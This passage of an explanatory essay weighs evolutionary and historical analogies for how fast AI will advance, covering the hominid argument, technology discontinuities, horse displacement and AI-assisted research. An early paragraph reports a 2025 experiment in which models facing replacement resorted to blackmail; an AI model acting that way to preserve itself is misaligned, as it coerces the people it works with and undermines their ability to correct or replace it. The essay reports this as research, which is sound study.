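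On this view, a model is general because the record is broad, and it could easily be general in a way that no animal is. According to Hua's *The Man Who Summoned Ghosts*, Karpathy suggested that ghosts may be to animals what planes are to birds. He also thought that developers could and should make models more like animals over time.

Language models have already become somewhat more like animals. Karpathy's *2025 LLM Year in Review*, published that December, attributes most of the year's progress to much longer runs of reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can mark, with models of about the same size as before. A system that acts, gets a result and adjusts is learning a little like an animal, although mathematics problems are very different from an animal's environment. The "sprinkle" of reinforcement learning has become a large part of training, so the word "ghost" describes Astra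 less well than it describes GPT-3.

AI's lack of survival drives is also less certain than the metaphor suggests. *The Selfish Machine* sets out the optimistic argument that AI should be free of selfishness and hunger for power because natural selection did not produce it. But the documents that models imitate are full of people trying to stay alive. In 2025 Anthropic put models from several companies into invented situations in which someone planned to replace them, and many resorted to blackmail. The models may only have been continuing a familiar kind of story, but that would make little difference to the person being blackmailed.

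### An uneven set of skills

If models learn from documents and from tasks with checkable answers, they should be strong on work that resembles either and weaker elsewhere. People in the field call this a jagged profile. Karpathy's explanation is that human brains developed under pressure to keep a tribe alive in the jungle, while models are rewarded for imitating text, solving puzzles and pleasing the users who rate them.

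In 2026, the AI model Astra settled open conjectures and learned unfamiliar games in few moves, but it was worse than its predecessor at banking support. Opus 5's performance was uneven even from one puzzle game to the next.

Scores on such different tests have no common unit, so they can't show how jagged a model is. But they do undermine inferring ability in one field from ability in another, which works fairly well for people. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so someone who can prove a new theorem can almost certainly learn to answer questions about overdrafts. Similarly, Ilić and Gignac (2024) found that among nearly 600 language models, those with high scores on one test usually had high scores on the rest. This means that a better model is better than other models at most things, but a model that matches a professor in one field may still fall short of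 a clerk in another.

Human abilities are also uneven, as Karpathy acknowledged. Almost anyone can pick out a friend's face in a crowd, but almost nobody can remember a page of a telephone directory. People seldom notice this unevenness because they judge ability by what they can do themselves. Models look erratic by that standard, though people would look even worse if they were judged by a calculator's.

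### What would a dog-level AI be?

Researchers sometimes speak of "dog-level" or "mouse-level" AI, as though every system could be ranked among animal species. Rohin Shah and Buck Shlegeris, two AI safety researchers, defined a dog-level network as one that would do about as well as a dog if it replaced the brain in a dog's body. They added that such a network might be superhuman at many things in other settings.

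The definition works poorly for the models people use. Nobody has tested whether a language model can control a dog's muscles and interpret signals from its nose, and it would probably fail even to stay standing. Dogs can't do the work language models are used for, such as drafting a lease. Using the dog's neuron count as the standard instead brings back the problem with bears and ravens, and an artificial "neuron" is also far simpler than a living one.

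Biologists are wary of ranking even animals on a single scale of intelligence. *Mixed Signals and Interspecies Variation in the Plasticity of Adult Mammal Brains* argues that large-brained primates can't meaningfully be called "more evolved" or uniformly "more intelligent" than other mammals. A dog, for example, can follow a scent that its owner can't detect, but it can't read a map. Placing language models on the same scale as mammals is harder still to justify, because they lack the common ancestor, body plan and need to eat that mammals share.

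The ladder also implies that AI will match dogs before it matches people. In 2024 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, dismissed worries about superhuman AI on the ground that researchers had no design for a system smarter than a house cat. He had a point about the abilities he had in mind, which were a cat's grasp of the physical world and its ability to plan a jump. But Hans Moravec had observed in 1988 that computers could reach adult standards on intelligence tests or at draughts long before they could see and move about as well as a one-year-old. AI has since developed in the same order, with language models writing essays and proofs while household robots still struggle in unfamiliar kitchens. A model's failure to match a cat's physical abilities is therefore a poor guide to how close it is to doing an accountant's work.

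## Do bursts in evolution predict sudden jumps in AI?

Chimpanzees and humans have similar brains, but only humans have built cities and landed on the Moon. Some writers on AI warn that if a fairly small change to an ape's brain was enough to make engineering possible, a fairly small change to an AI model might turn a mediocre system into an extremely capable one with little notice. People in the field call this the hominid variation argument.

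Its best-known advocate is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, an institute that studies the risks of advanced AI. In 2008, during a long debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he wrote *Surprised by Brains*, a dialogue between two observers who have never seen an intelligence and wonder what early humans might do. The sceptical one points out that chimpanzees split from the human line only a few million years ago and share 95% of the human genome, and argues that if humans are good at exchanging ideas, chimpanzees should be 95% as good. The other replies that there may be "discontinuous returns on brain complexity", so that a small difference in brains makes an enormous difference in results. For example, learning might compound over a long childhood, or thinking might have a threshold that a brain missing one part can't reach.

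Yudkowsky told readers the main point was to show how surprising human intelligence would have seemed beforehand. One reader said the story makes radical change look possible but not probable.

### Bigger brains and better wiring

Yudkowsky made a fuller case in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), starting from the fact that the human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. If a mutation let an animal do the same thinking on 19%, and more thinking would bring it little benefit, its descendants should evolve smaller brains and use the energy for something else, such as fighting disease. Our ancestors' brains instead grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, by Yudkowsky's figure. (The neuron counts in the previous section give a ratio of about three.) He concludes that better wiring had made a larger brain more valuable, much as more efficient lamps can lead people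 to spend more on lighting.

Yudkowsky also sees no sign that each improvement took evolution much longer than the one before. Natural selection worked in the same blind way throughout and still produced large gains. An AI that could redesign itself would get better at finding improvements, so he expects it either to stall without outside help or to improve very quickly. But our ancestors never redesigned their own brains, so the fossil record can't support that prediction. At most it supports the claim that small changes to a brain can have very large effects.

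Written out as premises, the argument combines established biology with guesses:

| Premise | Status |
|---|---|
| The human and chimpanzee lines parted some six million years ago | Biological fact, give or take a couple of million years |
| The two brains have much the same structure | Biological fact, though nobody knows how much the small differences in cells and genes matter |
| Humans have changed the world far more than chimpanzees have | Fact |
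| They did so mainly because each human is much more intelligent | Disputed, since many researchers give much of the credit to culture |
| Evolution had favoured that kind of intelligence for a long time beforehand | Disputed |
| Small changes to an AI model can have equally large effects | Assumption about AI |
| Developers won't already have got most of the benefit from weaker models | Assumption about AI |

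The dates make human evolution a less clear example of a sudden leap, because the brain changed slowly and its largest effects came quickly, long afterwards. According to an essay in Inference, human brain volume roughly tripled over 2.5 million years. *Homo sapiens* then lived by hunting and gathering for most of its roughly 300,000 years, and farming began only about 12,000 years ago. The people who landed on the Moon had much the same brains as cave painters. Anyone who uses the human case to forecast AI therefore has to say whether they expect a jump in what a model can do or in what people do with it.

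### What was natural selection favouring?

Christiano (*Takeoff speeds*, 2018) rejected the premise that evolution had long favoured the abilities that made humans powerful. A chimpanzee's success depends very little on designing tools, doing science or adding to what others know, so natural selection did little to improve those abilities in chimpanzees. It doesn't favour traits because they will help distant descendants, and it acts mainly on individuals, who gain little by teaching the next generation even if the group gains a lot. Some simple changes might therefore have improved these abilities greatly. Once conditions changed and success began to depend on these abilities, they could improve quickly.

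Something similar happened in engineering with graphics chips, which manufacturers had steadily improved for years to run video games. Around 2010, researchers found that the chips were also excellent for training neural networks, and their value for that purpose shot up. Christiano expects no such surprise in the overall usefulness of AI, because developers are trying to improve usefulness at every stage.

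Developers' aims can also change quickly. If companies began training for games like those in ARC-AGI-3 after they saw the format, the sharp rise in scores resembles Christiano's account of evolution, in which a neglected ability improves fast as soon as something favours it. The rise doesn't refute him, since hardly any customers were paying for AI to play puzzle games.

*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds*, a reply to Christiano, describes all possible designs for a mind as a landscape whose height represents ability. Evolution crosses it in small steps. If those steps led to a very rapid climb, the landscape must have cliffs, where a small change in design greatly increases ability, and AI developers might come across them too. The post adds that developers aim at stand-ins for intelligence, such as skill at a game, since nobody can measure intelligence directly. A reader replied that, on Christiano's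 account, evolution was exploring other parts of the landscape until recently and then climbed at a steady pace, so there needn't be a cliff. Over millions of years, a species that finds a cliff would leave much the same record as one that comes late to a long slope. The post claims to offer only weak evidence for jumps.

### Could developers miss what evolution missed?

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020), Richard Ngo examined Christiano's reply. He focused on culture because intellectual work depends heavily on other people's knowledge. The reply depends on two claims. The first is that simple changes could have made chimpanzees, or other animals, much better at accumulating culture. The second is that AI developers will keep pursuing every simple change that would make their models much more capable. Ngo gave the first claim a 50% chance and the second 30%, and stressed that both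 questions were hard even to define.

He then considered why other animals have so little culture, and gave a rough probability that each of these explanations is the most important:

- Advanced culture isn't much use to an animal without human-level mental and social skills (40%).
- It would be useful, but natural selection doesn't favour it directly (45%).
- It is too complex for such an animal to acquire (15%).

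Only the explanation given 45% supports Christiano's argument. The other two, given a combined 55%, suggest that an ability can become valuable or reachable rather suddenly once other abilities are in place, which might also happen in AI.

Work by Lewis and Laland on the copying of skills shows how usefulness could rise that way. If each learner has a probability *p* of copying a skill correctly, the average length of the chain before the skill is lost is

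expected length = 1 ÷ (1 − *p*)

At 90% copying accuracy, a skill lasts about 10 steps, at 95% about 20, and at 99% about 100. As copying steadily improves, the time knowledge survives and the amount people can add to it therefore grow faster and faster.

Selection may have been weak because language needs both a speaker and a listener, and the listener has to trust the speaker. But animals have evolved other kinds of cooperation despite similar obstacles, often by starting among relatives. Ngo still considered weak selection the most probable explanation, because he could imagine chimpanzees acquiring useful cultural skills if people bred them for it over a few thousand years.

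He was more doubtful about developers. AI researchers largely dismissed neural networks after 1969, when Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book on the networks' limits, so a whole field can neglect a powerful idea for years. If an idea and computing power multiply each other's effects, finding the idea late, when computing power is plentiful, will produce a bigger jump than finding it earlier would have. Developers also can't always train for what they want. If they have to rely on skills carrying over from other tasks, as with the AI executive, their training could miss things much as evolution did.

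Ngo also saw a reason to expect smoother progress. An animal that lacks one essential ability dies, but people can make up for what an AI lacks. A model that drafts contracts well but checks them badly is still useful if a lawyer does the checking. It therefore provides much of its value before it can check contracts well, and gaining that skill later causes a less sudden change. Overall, Ngo became only slightly more inclined to expect a very fast takeoff.

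### When knowledge began to accumulate

Many anthropologists think that humans pulled ahead because each generation kept and added to what earlier ones had learned. A child can learn to use the bow, the boat and arithmetic, though nobody could invent all three in one lifetime. In 2007, Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave similar tests to chimpanzees and to children aged two and a half, and the results fit this view. Both groups got about 68% right on problems about space, quantity and cause. On problems that involved learning from others or reading their intentions, the children got about 74% right and the chimpanzees about half that.

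Culture still depends on a brain that can use it. Psychologists have raised chimpanzees in human homes, but none learned to hold a conversation. Yudkowsky argues that even chimpanzees who could transfer skills directly from brain to brain would probably never understand linear algebra. Researchers also disagree about what started the process. Some point to larger social groups, some to competition to outwit rivals, and others to selection against aggression. Until they know, they can't say how much of the human advantage came from better brains rather than shared knowledge.

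If humans leapt ahead mainly because they accumulated knowledge, the leap may have been a one-off, since a species can only start accumulating once. Yudkowsky raised this objection to his own argument. He answered that humans may have barely begun, because speech and writing pass on knowledge slowly and imperfectly, whereas AI systems might copy complete skills to one another. He also asked why the printing press seemed to bring greater returns than speech or writing if humans had already passed the important threshold. Drimmer's criticisms suggest that historians would dispute how much of those returns the press caused.

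In reply to *Surprised by Brains*, Hanson argued that species can't normally exchange genes, so chimpanzees had no way to acquire a useful change in human brains. Human societies do copy one another, which has limited how far any of them could get ahead. AI companies hire one another's staff and study one another's products, so they are more like societies than species in this respect. That makes it harder for one company to leave the others behind, though AI as a whole could still advance suddenly.

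### Pope's bottleneck

Quintin Pope, an AI alignment researcher, used the cultural account in 2023 to argue that the human leap is no evidence for a similar leap in AI. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, a critical reply, quotes the central steps of his argument: animals learn throughout their lives, but when they die, what they learned is lost, and only a slight change in the species' genes carries over.

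By Pope's rough estimate, even a brain that makes only two small adjustments a second makes about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. If culture saves just one ten-thousandth of what each generation learns, knowledge would still accumulate about 100,000 times faster than evolution could add it to the genes. This speedup could happen once culture began to save some of the learning that had been going to waste, without any sudden improvement in the individual brain.

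AI developers don't waste learning on this scale. They put most of their computation into training one large model, which keeps what it learns in its weights. They often train the next model from scratch, but it uses far more computation than the last. If each model used ten times as much as the one before, reusing the computation from all the earlier models would add only about 11% to the newest model's total. Pope compares evolution to a car company that fitted landmines as hubcaps. Its cars blow up, but other manufacturers learn nothing from this about the safety of their own.

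Critics objected that other animals pass on knowledge too. Young chimpanzees in West Africa learn to crack nuts with stones by watching their elders, and archaeologists have found chimpanzee stone tools there that are about 4,300 years old. If passing on knowledge were enough, chimpanzees should have advanced rapidly too. Pope's account still works if each generation has to pass on more than it received, which chimpanzees apparently don't. But it would then need to explain why only humans managed this, and better brains may be part of the answer.

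Even if the explanation is incomplete, Pope has shown that a sudden rise in what a species achieves needn't mean a sudden rise in what its members can learn. He did think AI might advance abruptly for other reasons, for instance by helping with AI research or improving its own training data.

### Models that keep what they learn

Current models resemble Pope's animals in that their weights stay fixed in use, so most of what they work out for a user is lost unless somebody saves it. Some of Pope's critics therefore expect a comparable change when models can learn continuously from experience. They point out that mathematicians isolated for a month with only pens and paper would learn more mathematics without any new data. AlphaZero reached superhuman play at board games this way within days. If somebody made the method work reliably for a general model, its abilities might rise just as fast,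 and developers could give every copy what one copy had learned.

Pope's defenders replied that continuous learning is just one possible improvement in algorithms, and that there is no special reason to expect it all at once. They argued that crude forms of learning from experience already existed and that developers would probably improve them gradually. Models now practise a great deal before release, through longer runs of reinforcement learning, which probably leaves less for continuous learning to add.

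How much learning is lost matters more than whether any is lost. Pope estimates that animals' lives contained about a billion times as many learning steps as evolution did. A model's weights, by contrast, already hold most of what it has learned. For continuous learning to cause a leap as large as the human one, users' conversations and agents' working hours would have to contain far more learning than training does. They may still contain enough to matter in a job like a chief executive's.

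### The Cambrian explosion

An even more famous burst began about 540 million years ago, when most of the major groups of animals appeared in the fossil record within perhaps 20 million years. Many early animals died out without descendants, and the survivors founded the groups that exist today. The 2023 Scientific American opinion article *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI’s Future* argues from this history that what happens early in AI may matter most, so people have more influence over it now than they will later.

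The same article treats the long run-up to the Cambrian explosion as a reason to expect AI to advance gradually and become part of existing companies and institutions. Large animals and plants needed cells that could stick together, communicate and control their genes in elaborate ways, and these abilities arose bit by bit. Large organisms such as redwoods and whales did not suddenly appear when oxygen levels became suitable. Ngo, however, lists the explosion as a plausible example of a big evolutionary discontinuity. Both descriptions can be right, because the variety of animals rose quickly after the abilities they needed had accumulated slowly.

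The roboticist Gill Pratt also had variety in mind in 2015, when he asked whether robots were about to have a Cambrian explosion. He thought that machines able to learn and to share what they learned might spread into many new uses. His forecast is about how many kinds of AI there will be, and it could come true without any single system making a leap in ability.

It is well established that the fossils show a burst and that its survivors founded later groups. Biologists disagree about how sudden it was, since genetic evidence suggests that many of the lineages are considerably older than their first fossils. They also disagree about its cause and the role of luck. Stephen Jay Gould argued that a rerun of the Cambrian would produce a very different set of animals, while Simon Conway Morris replied that separate lineages often evolve similar solutions.

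Early choices in AI are easier to undo than those in evolution, although the analogy assumes they are equally hard. An animal's basic body plan is difficult to change because so much of its embryonic growth depends on it, and an extinct group never returns. Engineers can replace a design within a few years and can revive an abandoned one, as they did with neural networks. Early choices in AI could still last, but more likely because of laws, contracts and users' habits.

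*Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?* includes a discussion of whether bursts in evolution and bursts in training are linked. One contributor compares punctuated equilibrium, in which species change little for long periods and then change quickly, with "grokking", in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later, sometimes quite abruptly, learns the rule behind them. Another contributor objects that the causes differ, because punctuated equilibrium comes from changing conditions, whereas grokking happens while the training task stays the same. If so, the two have in common only that change is sometimes faster than at other times. The first contributor accepts that the comparison isn't a central example.

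### Observations that would favour each side

Yudkowsky's view would gain support if a small change in a model's design or size produced a large gain across many kinds of work. The gain would have to include work that developers had already been trying hard to improve, because Christiano's argument allows for jumps in neglected abilities. Christiano's view gains support whenever a weaker version of an ability is useful and sells before the strong version exists. A leap that came from a simple idea researchers had overlooked for years would support Ngo's doubts about developers.

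Developers could test the claim about continuous learning by letting one copy of a model keep what it learned over several months of work, while an identical copy started afresh each day, and then comparing the two on jobs neither had done before. If the first copy's lead grew faster and faster, that would support Pope's critics by showing a change comparable to the one in evolution. If the lead soon levelled off, or applied only to jobs the copy had practised, the result would support Pope.

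New evidence about human origins could also shift the debate. If geneticists traced much of the human advantage in reasoning to a few late mutations, Yudkowsky's reading would become more plausible, because small changes would have greatly improved individual minds. Archaeologists would strengthen the cultural account if they found that toolkits grew richer mainly where populations were larger and better connected, with no change in brains. Neither finding would show that AI training works the same way.

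## How often have technologies advanced by jumps?

The emergence of humans and the Cambrian explosion each happened once, so they provide little evidence of how often to expect a leap. Technology offers many more cases, often with dates and measurements. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020) collected such records to see how surprising a jump in AI would be. The researchers included Daniel Kokotajlo, who made the case from aeroplanes.

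### Measuring a jump in years

The researchers expressed each advance as the number of years that the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate:

size of jump = (gain since the last record ÷ earlier gain per year) − years since the last record

In their example, a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new device now reaches 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the earlier rate but took five, so the jump is 95 years. Where earlier progress had been exponential, growing by a steady percentage each year, they compared percentage gains instead.

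They recorded jumps of more than ten years' worth of progress and called those of over a hundred years "large". They called a jump "robust" if it clearly broke with an established trend, because a new point can easily miss the trend line when the earlier data are sparse or erratic.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reported ten events that produced large, robust jumps. Grace gives the number of trends examined as 37 in one part of her account and 38 in another.

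| Event | What jumped | Size in years |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of the largest ship | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Height reached by a man-made object | 227 |
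| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power for a given weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon crossing the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest temperature at which a material conducts without resistance | 140 |

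Some of these were not very useful. The *Great Eastern* ran at a loss for years and apparently never filled its holds. The Paris Gun was inaccurate and fired a small shell, because the German army wanted to frighten Parisians more than to destroy the city. AI Impacts counted an average of 4.6 jumps of any kind per trend for single features of a product, such as the size of a ship, but only 0.3 for measures of how well a product did its main job, and none of those were large. This supports Paul Christiano's view that progress is smoother where people are working hardest for it, though the second figure comes from only six trends.

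Several famous inventions produced no large, robust jump. Penicillin did not make deaths from syphilis fall abruptly, because earlier treatments had already improved greatly. The printing press mainly changed the rate of progress, and the doubling time of European book production fell from 104 years to 43. Neither of the two AI trends contained a jump of even ten years. Chess programs' ratings rose smoothly from 1984 to 2018, and the image-recognition network AlexNet was only a few years ahead of its short trend.

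Grace also noticed that 15 of the trends had sharply changed pace, and that in 14 of them a change coincided with a jump. She called this a quick observation that somebody should check. If the pattern is real, a jump is a warning that more fast progress may follow.

### Why a third is not the base rate

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large, robust jump. The researchers treat this figure as a loose upper limit for similar technologies, because they were looking for jumps when they chose the trends. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains that they gathered about ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a reward, and searching for pictures of abrupt graphs, then chose cases that looked promising and had usable data.

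*A prior for technological discontinuities* tries to avoid this bias by starting from 50 technologies, including aviation, candle-making and condoms, in a Wikipedia list whose editors presumably weren't thinking about jumps. Its author read about each one and judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably hadn't. Twelve of the 19 discontinuities were "big", or 24% of the 50 technologies. The author then guessed that a third of the big ones would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, leaving four, or 8%.

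The survey uses a better sample, but its measurements are less reliable because one person made the judgments, mostly from Wikipedia entries. A reader familiar with AI Impacts' procedure points out in the discussion below the survey that the two percentages come from different stages of selection. AI Impacts' 32% is the share of already promising candidates that had a large, robust jump. Eight technologies appear in both projects, and AI Impacts had confirmed jumps in three of them.

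How often jumps occur also depends on what counts as one technology. Robotics contains hundreds of separate lines of work, so a jump somewhere in it is much more likely than a jump in candle-making. AI is a broad field too, and many jumps within it would matter little to the dispute over takeoff. The same reader suggests that a sudden gain in diagnosing cancer would be less worrying than one in predicting world politics.

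For AI, the survey's author raised the estimate to a 30% chance of ever having a large, robust jump, at a rate of perhaps 2% a year if it is that kind of technology. Over ten years this comes to

0.30 × (1 − 0.98¹⁰) ≈ 5.5%

The author admits that the adjustment for AI wasn't principled, so the result is only a rough guide. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* also considers a particular jump quite unlikely by default, and finds the arguments that AGI would be an exception "uncompelling, but not decisively so".

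### Nuclear weapons by weight and by price

Engineers rate an explosive by how many kilograms of TNT would do the same work as one kilogram of it. Over roughly a thousand years, this rating rose from about 0.5 for gunpowder to about 2 for the best chemical explosives, doubling about once every five centuries. The plutonium bomb of 1945 had a rating of about 4,500. That was another eleven doublings, which would have taken about 5,500 years at the old rate. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses more exact data and puts the jump at about 7,000 years of progress. Other reasonable assumptions about the earlier trend still give more than 3,000 years.

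The price of an explosion shows no such leap. The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb, cost about $20 billion in 2014 dollars. By 1946 it had produced nine bombs, each equal to about 20,000 tons of TNT, so the average cost was

$20 billion ÷ (9 × 20,000 tons) ≈ $111,000 per ton

Excluding development, an additional early nuclear bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, compared with about $10,500 for a ton of TNT in 1920, in the same dollars. The evidence is thin, because the bomb's price comes from an anecdote about an officer's remark before take-off, and the TNT price leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb. AI Impacts could not find enough earlier prices to measure a jump, but the first nuclear weapons were probably not much cheaper than conventional ones for the same explosive power. Later nuclear weapons were much cheaper, at perhaps $400 per ton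 for a 2013 American plan.

AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that the difference arises because people care more about cost than about power for a given weight. They search hard for small savings, which add up to steady progress.

The bomb's history also shows how a jump could occur in something people value highly. According to AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, the United States tried to build the bomb almost as soon as it realised it was feasible, so the bomb was apparently already worth a huge investment when physicists discovered it was possible. Richard Ngo similarly worries about simple ideas that AI researchers have overlooked.

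A reader of *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* thinks that looking for a smooth measure misses the point. Nuclear fuel holds about a million times as much energy as the same weight of chemical explosive, and this shaped world politics after 1945 regardless of what a ton of explosive cost. The reader adds that physicists could have foreseen the bomb's power from measurements of atomic masses, but not from the history of gunpowder and TNT. This is a good objection in the case of the bomb, but forecasters have no equivalent measurements for AI and have to rely on trends.

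### A telegraph cable that could be slower than a ship

Before 1858 the fastest way to send a message between New York and London was by ship, which took over a week. That summer the first transatlantic telegraph cable carried a 98-word message from Queen Victoria in about 16 hours. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* rates the cable as a jump of 2,085 years of progress at the earlier rate for a message of 140 characters.

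The length of the message matters a great deal. The Queen's message travelled at about six words an hour. At that rate, as Grace works out, a letter of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. The researchers admit that 140 characters was a somewhat arbitrary choice. They had also expected a jump to be more likely on this measure, because it leaves out the telegraph lines that already ran over land. The amount of information that a cable could carry, and how far, shows no jump of even ten years between 1840 and 2015, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020). (That page carries a warning about uncorrected errors, which AI Impacts thinks don't affect this conclusion.)

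The jump also had little immediate use. Conversable Economist's *When Information Flows Became Fast* (2018) recounts that the signals were weak and operators had to confirm and repeat them. An engineer raised the voltage, which destroyed the cable's insulation after 400 messages. Lasting service began in 1866, when the *Great Eastern* laid a new cable.

*Observed patterns* argues that the first version of a major invention is usually terrible, because its makers give up everything else to reach one goal, and that rapid improvement tends to follow. The nuclear bomb was an exception because its materials were too scarce to waste on a useless prototype. If AI follows the usual pattern, a new ability should appear in a clumsy form some time before it has large effects, which would give people some warning if they didn't dismiss the clumsy version.

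### How steady progress can have sudden effects

Aeroplanes became faster year by year, but they did not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919, when sixteen years of gradual gains in speed produced a single jump. The Wrights' machine of 1903 could reach about 30 miles an hour. Grace calculates that if it had been able to cross the ocean at that speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the liners. But it could fly only a few hundred feet, and a crossing needed a range of some 1,600 miles. By the time an aeroplane could fly that far, aeroplanes were about four times as fast as the liners.

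A threshold in cost can have the same effect. Suppose an engine costs twice as much as a horse to do a job, and its cost falls slowly each year. For decades the horse's owner has no reason to switch. Then the engine becomes slightly cheaper than the horse, and everyone in the same position has a reason to switch at about the same time.

Andy Jones's 2025 essay *Horses* uses this history as a warning about AI. At the rate the essay gives, engines became about 38 times better over two centuries. Horses were little affected for a long time, but then 90% of those in the United States disappeared between 1930 and 1950.

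The evidence supports the claim about the long calm. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* reports that England's horse population grew throughout the 1800s, even as steam power spread, and that the employment of horses in transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. Railways replaced horses on some journeys, but people found new work for them elsewhere. On American farms in 1900, animals still supplied most of the power and very few farmers ploughed by steam, according to *Economic History of Tractors in the United States*.

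The figure of 90% in twenty years is wrong, at least for farms. *1939 horses and mules* (2013), a blog's copy of what appears to be a text from 1939, gives about 19.1 million horses and mules on American farms around 1930. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959), a report for the US Department of Agriculture, gives 7.8 million in 1950, a fall of 59%. *Horses and Mules*, from the agricultural census, gives 7.6 million for the same year. Including horses in cities doesn't bring the fall close to 90%. *Time* put them at about 1.8 million in the 1920s, and even if all of them had survived until 1930 and gone by 1950, the total would have fallen by only 63%.

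The number of animals did fall by nearly 90%, but this took about forty years, from more than 25 million in 1920 to fewer than 3 million in 1959, according to the census's *Livestock and Livestock Products*. *1938* (2013), on the same blog, dates the peak for horses alone to 1915, at 21.4 million.

Csorba's figures also show how much the impression of suddenness depends on the measure:

| Period | Total fall | Fall per year | Animals lost per year |
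|---|---|---|---|
| 1920–1940 | 44% | 2.9% | About 570,000 |
| 1940–1950 | 46% | 6.0% | About 670,000 |
| 1950–1958 | 57% | 10.0% | About 550,000 |

As a percentage, the decline more than tripled in speed. As a number of animals, it hardly changed pace.

Farmers didn't all reach the threshold at the same time. A 1943 study in the American South found that a tractor cut the running costs of some jobs by up to half compared with mules, but a farmer with a few acres of cotton or tobacco usually couldn't afford a tractor and its implements. Many other farmers kept animals they rarely used. In 1956, about two-thirds of the farms that still worked horses or mules did so on fewer than ten days a year, so the amount of work done by animals fell faster than their numbers. Olmstead and Rhode, in *Reshaping the Landscape*, treat the change as a question of when farmers replaced old equipment, and conclude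 that it was much faster than historians had generally thought.

Jones's argument still holds in a weaker form after these corrections. Engines improved for about two centuries before the number of horses fell, and the fall took four decades. Someone who wants to know when AI will displace people from a job should therefore compare the cost of having a model do it, including checking its work, with the cost of a person. A graph of the model's ability alone won't show when the model becomes cheaper, which will probably happen at different times for different employers.

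### AI against its own trend

AI Impacts' method is easy to apply to current models. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single Capabilities Index. The best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024. It was 162.5 in June 2026 and 167 in September, when GPT-6 Astra came out. The gain is

4.5 points ÷ 15 points per year = 0.3 years

or about 3.6 months of progress. It took about three months, so Astra was a little over two weeks ahead of the trend.

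But measuring jumps in years makes them hard to detect in a field that already moves fast. To count as a ten-year jump, a model would have to raise the index by about 150 points at once, while the whole rise from GPT-4 in 2023 to Astra was about 41 points. Explosives could jump by thousands of years partly because they had improved so slowly before. A model that delivered two years of AI progress in a day would not appear in AI Impacts' list, but it would surprise people who had planned around the trend.

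Epoch estimates that the index rose nearly twice as fast after April 2024 as before. Grace found that such changes of pace usually came with jumps, but this one did not, at least by the ten-year standard.

Scores on individual tests can change much more abruptly than the index. On ARC-AGI-3, the best score with the standard harness rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in about six months. A percentage score makes such jumps more likely because it stays near zero while models lack a necessary skill, however much they improve in other ways. The test is also only six months old, so there is no long trend to compare the jump with. If models master different tests at different times, an average over many tests can rise smoothly even if each test's score jumps. Grace expected broad measures to be smoother for this reason, though she wasn't sure.

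People disagreed about whether GPT-3 was a jump because they used different measures. With 175 billion parameters, it was about ten times the size of the largest earlier language model, which Microsoft had introduced only a few months before. Some participants in the discussion of *A prior for technological discontinuities* saw this as a possible jump. Others replied that its text prediction had improved about as much as scaling laws implied, so any jump was in how much OpenAI was willing to spend. The distinction helps with forecasting, since a large increase in spending is often visible in advance, but it matters less to people who have to deal with the resulting model.

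METR, an organisation that tests AI models, offers a measure closer to practical work. Its "time horizon" is the length of task that a model can complete with 50% success, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Recent estimates suggest that this horizon doubles about every four months. At that rate, a jump of ten years' progress would be thirty doublings, which would take the horizon from 16 hours to about two million years, so the old ten-year threshold makes no sense for this measure.

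A more immediate problem is that METR's current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR gave this warning in May 2026, when it put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. Until METR has longer tasks, a jump in the horizon could look much like ordinary progress, and so could a slowdown.

### When a technology helps to improve itself

An AI model can help develop its successor by writing code, running experiments and suggesting new methods. A better telegraph cable did little to help anyone invent the next one. Engineers do use computers to design computer chips, but people have still done most of the thinking. If AI takes over more of the research that improves AI, progress could speed up with each model, and the record of other technologies would be a poor guide to how AI will advance.

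Anthropic estimated that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work. The company also reported that it had not found a sustained doubling of its pace of progress due to AI.

Simple arithmetic shows why the two findings are compatible. Suppose that a share *s* of the work passes to AI, which does it instantly, while people do the rest as fast as before. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

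1 ÷ (1 − *s*)

With *s* at 26%, the pace increases by a factor of about 1.35. Doubling it would require *s* to be 50%, and a tenfold increase would require 90%. The real effect could be smaller, because AI also takes time and experiments must wait for computing power. It could also be larger if models help people with the remaining work or carry out projects nobody would otherwise have attempted.

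Both findings come from a company assessing itself, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the 26%. The speed at which the share rose is more striking than its level. If it kept rising at close to that rate, the absence of a doubling in 2026 would be little reason to rule one out in 2027. But the first quarter of the work handed to AI may well have been the easiest.

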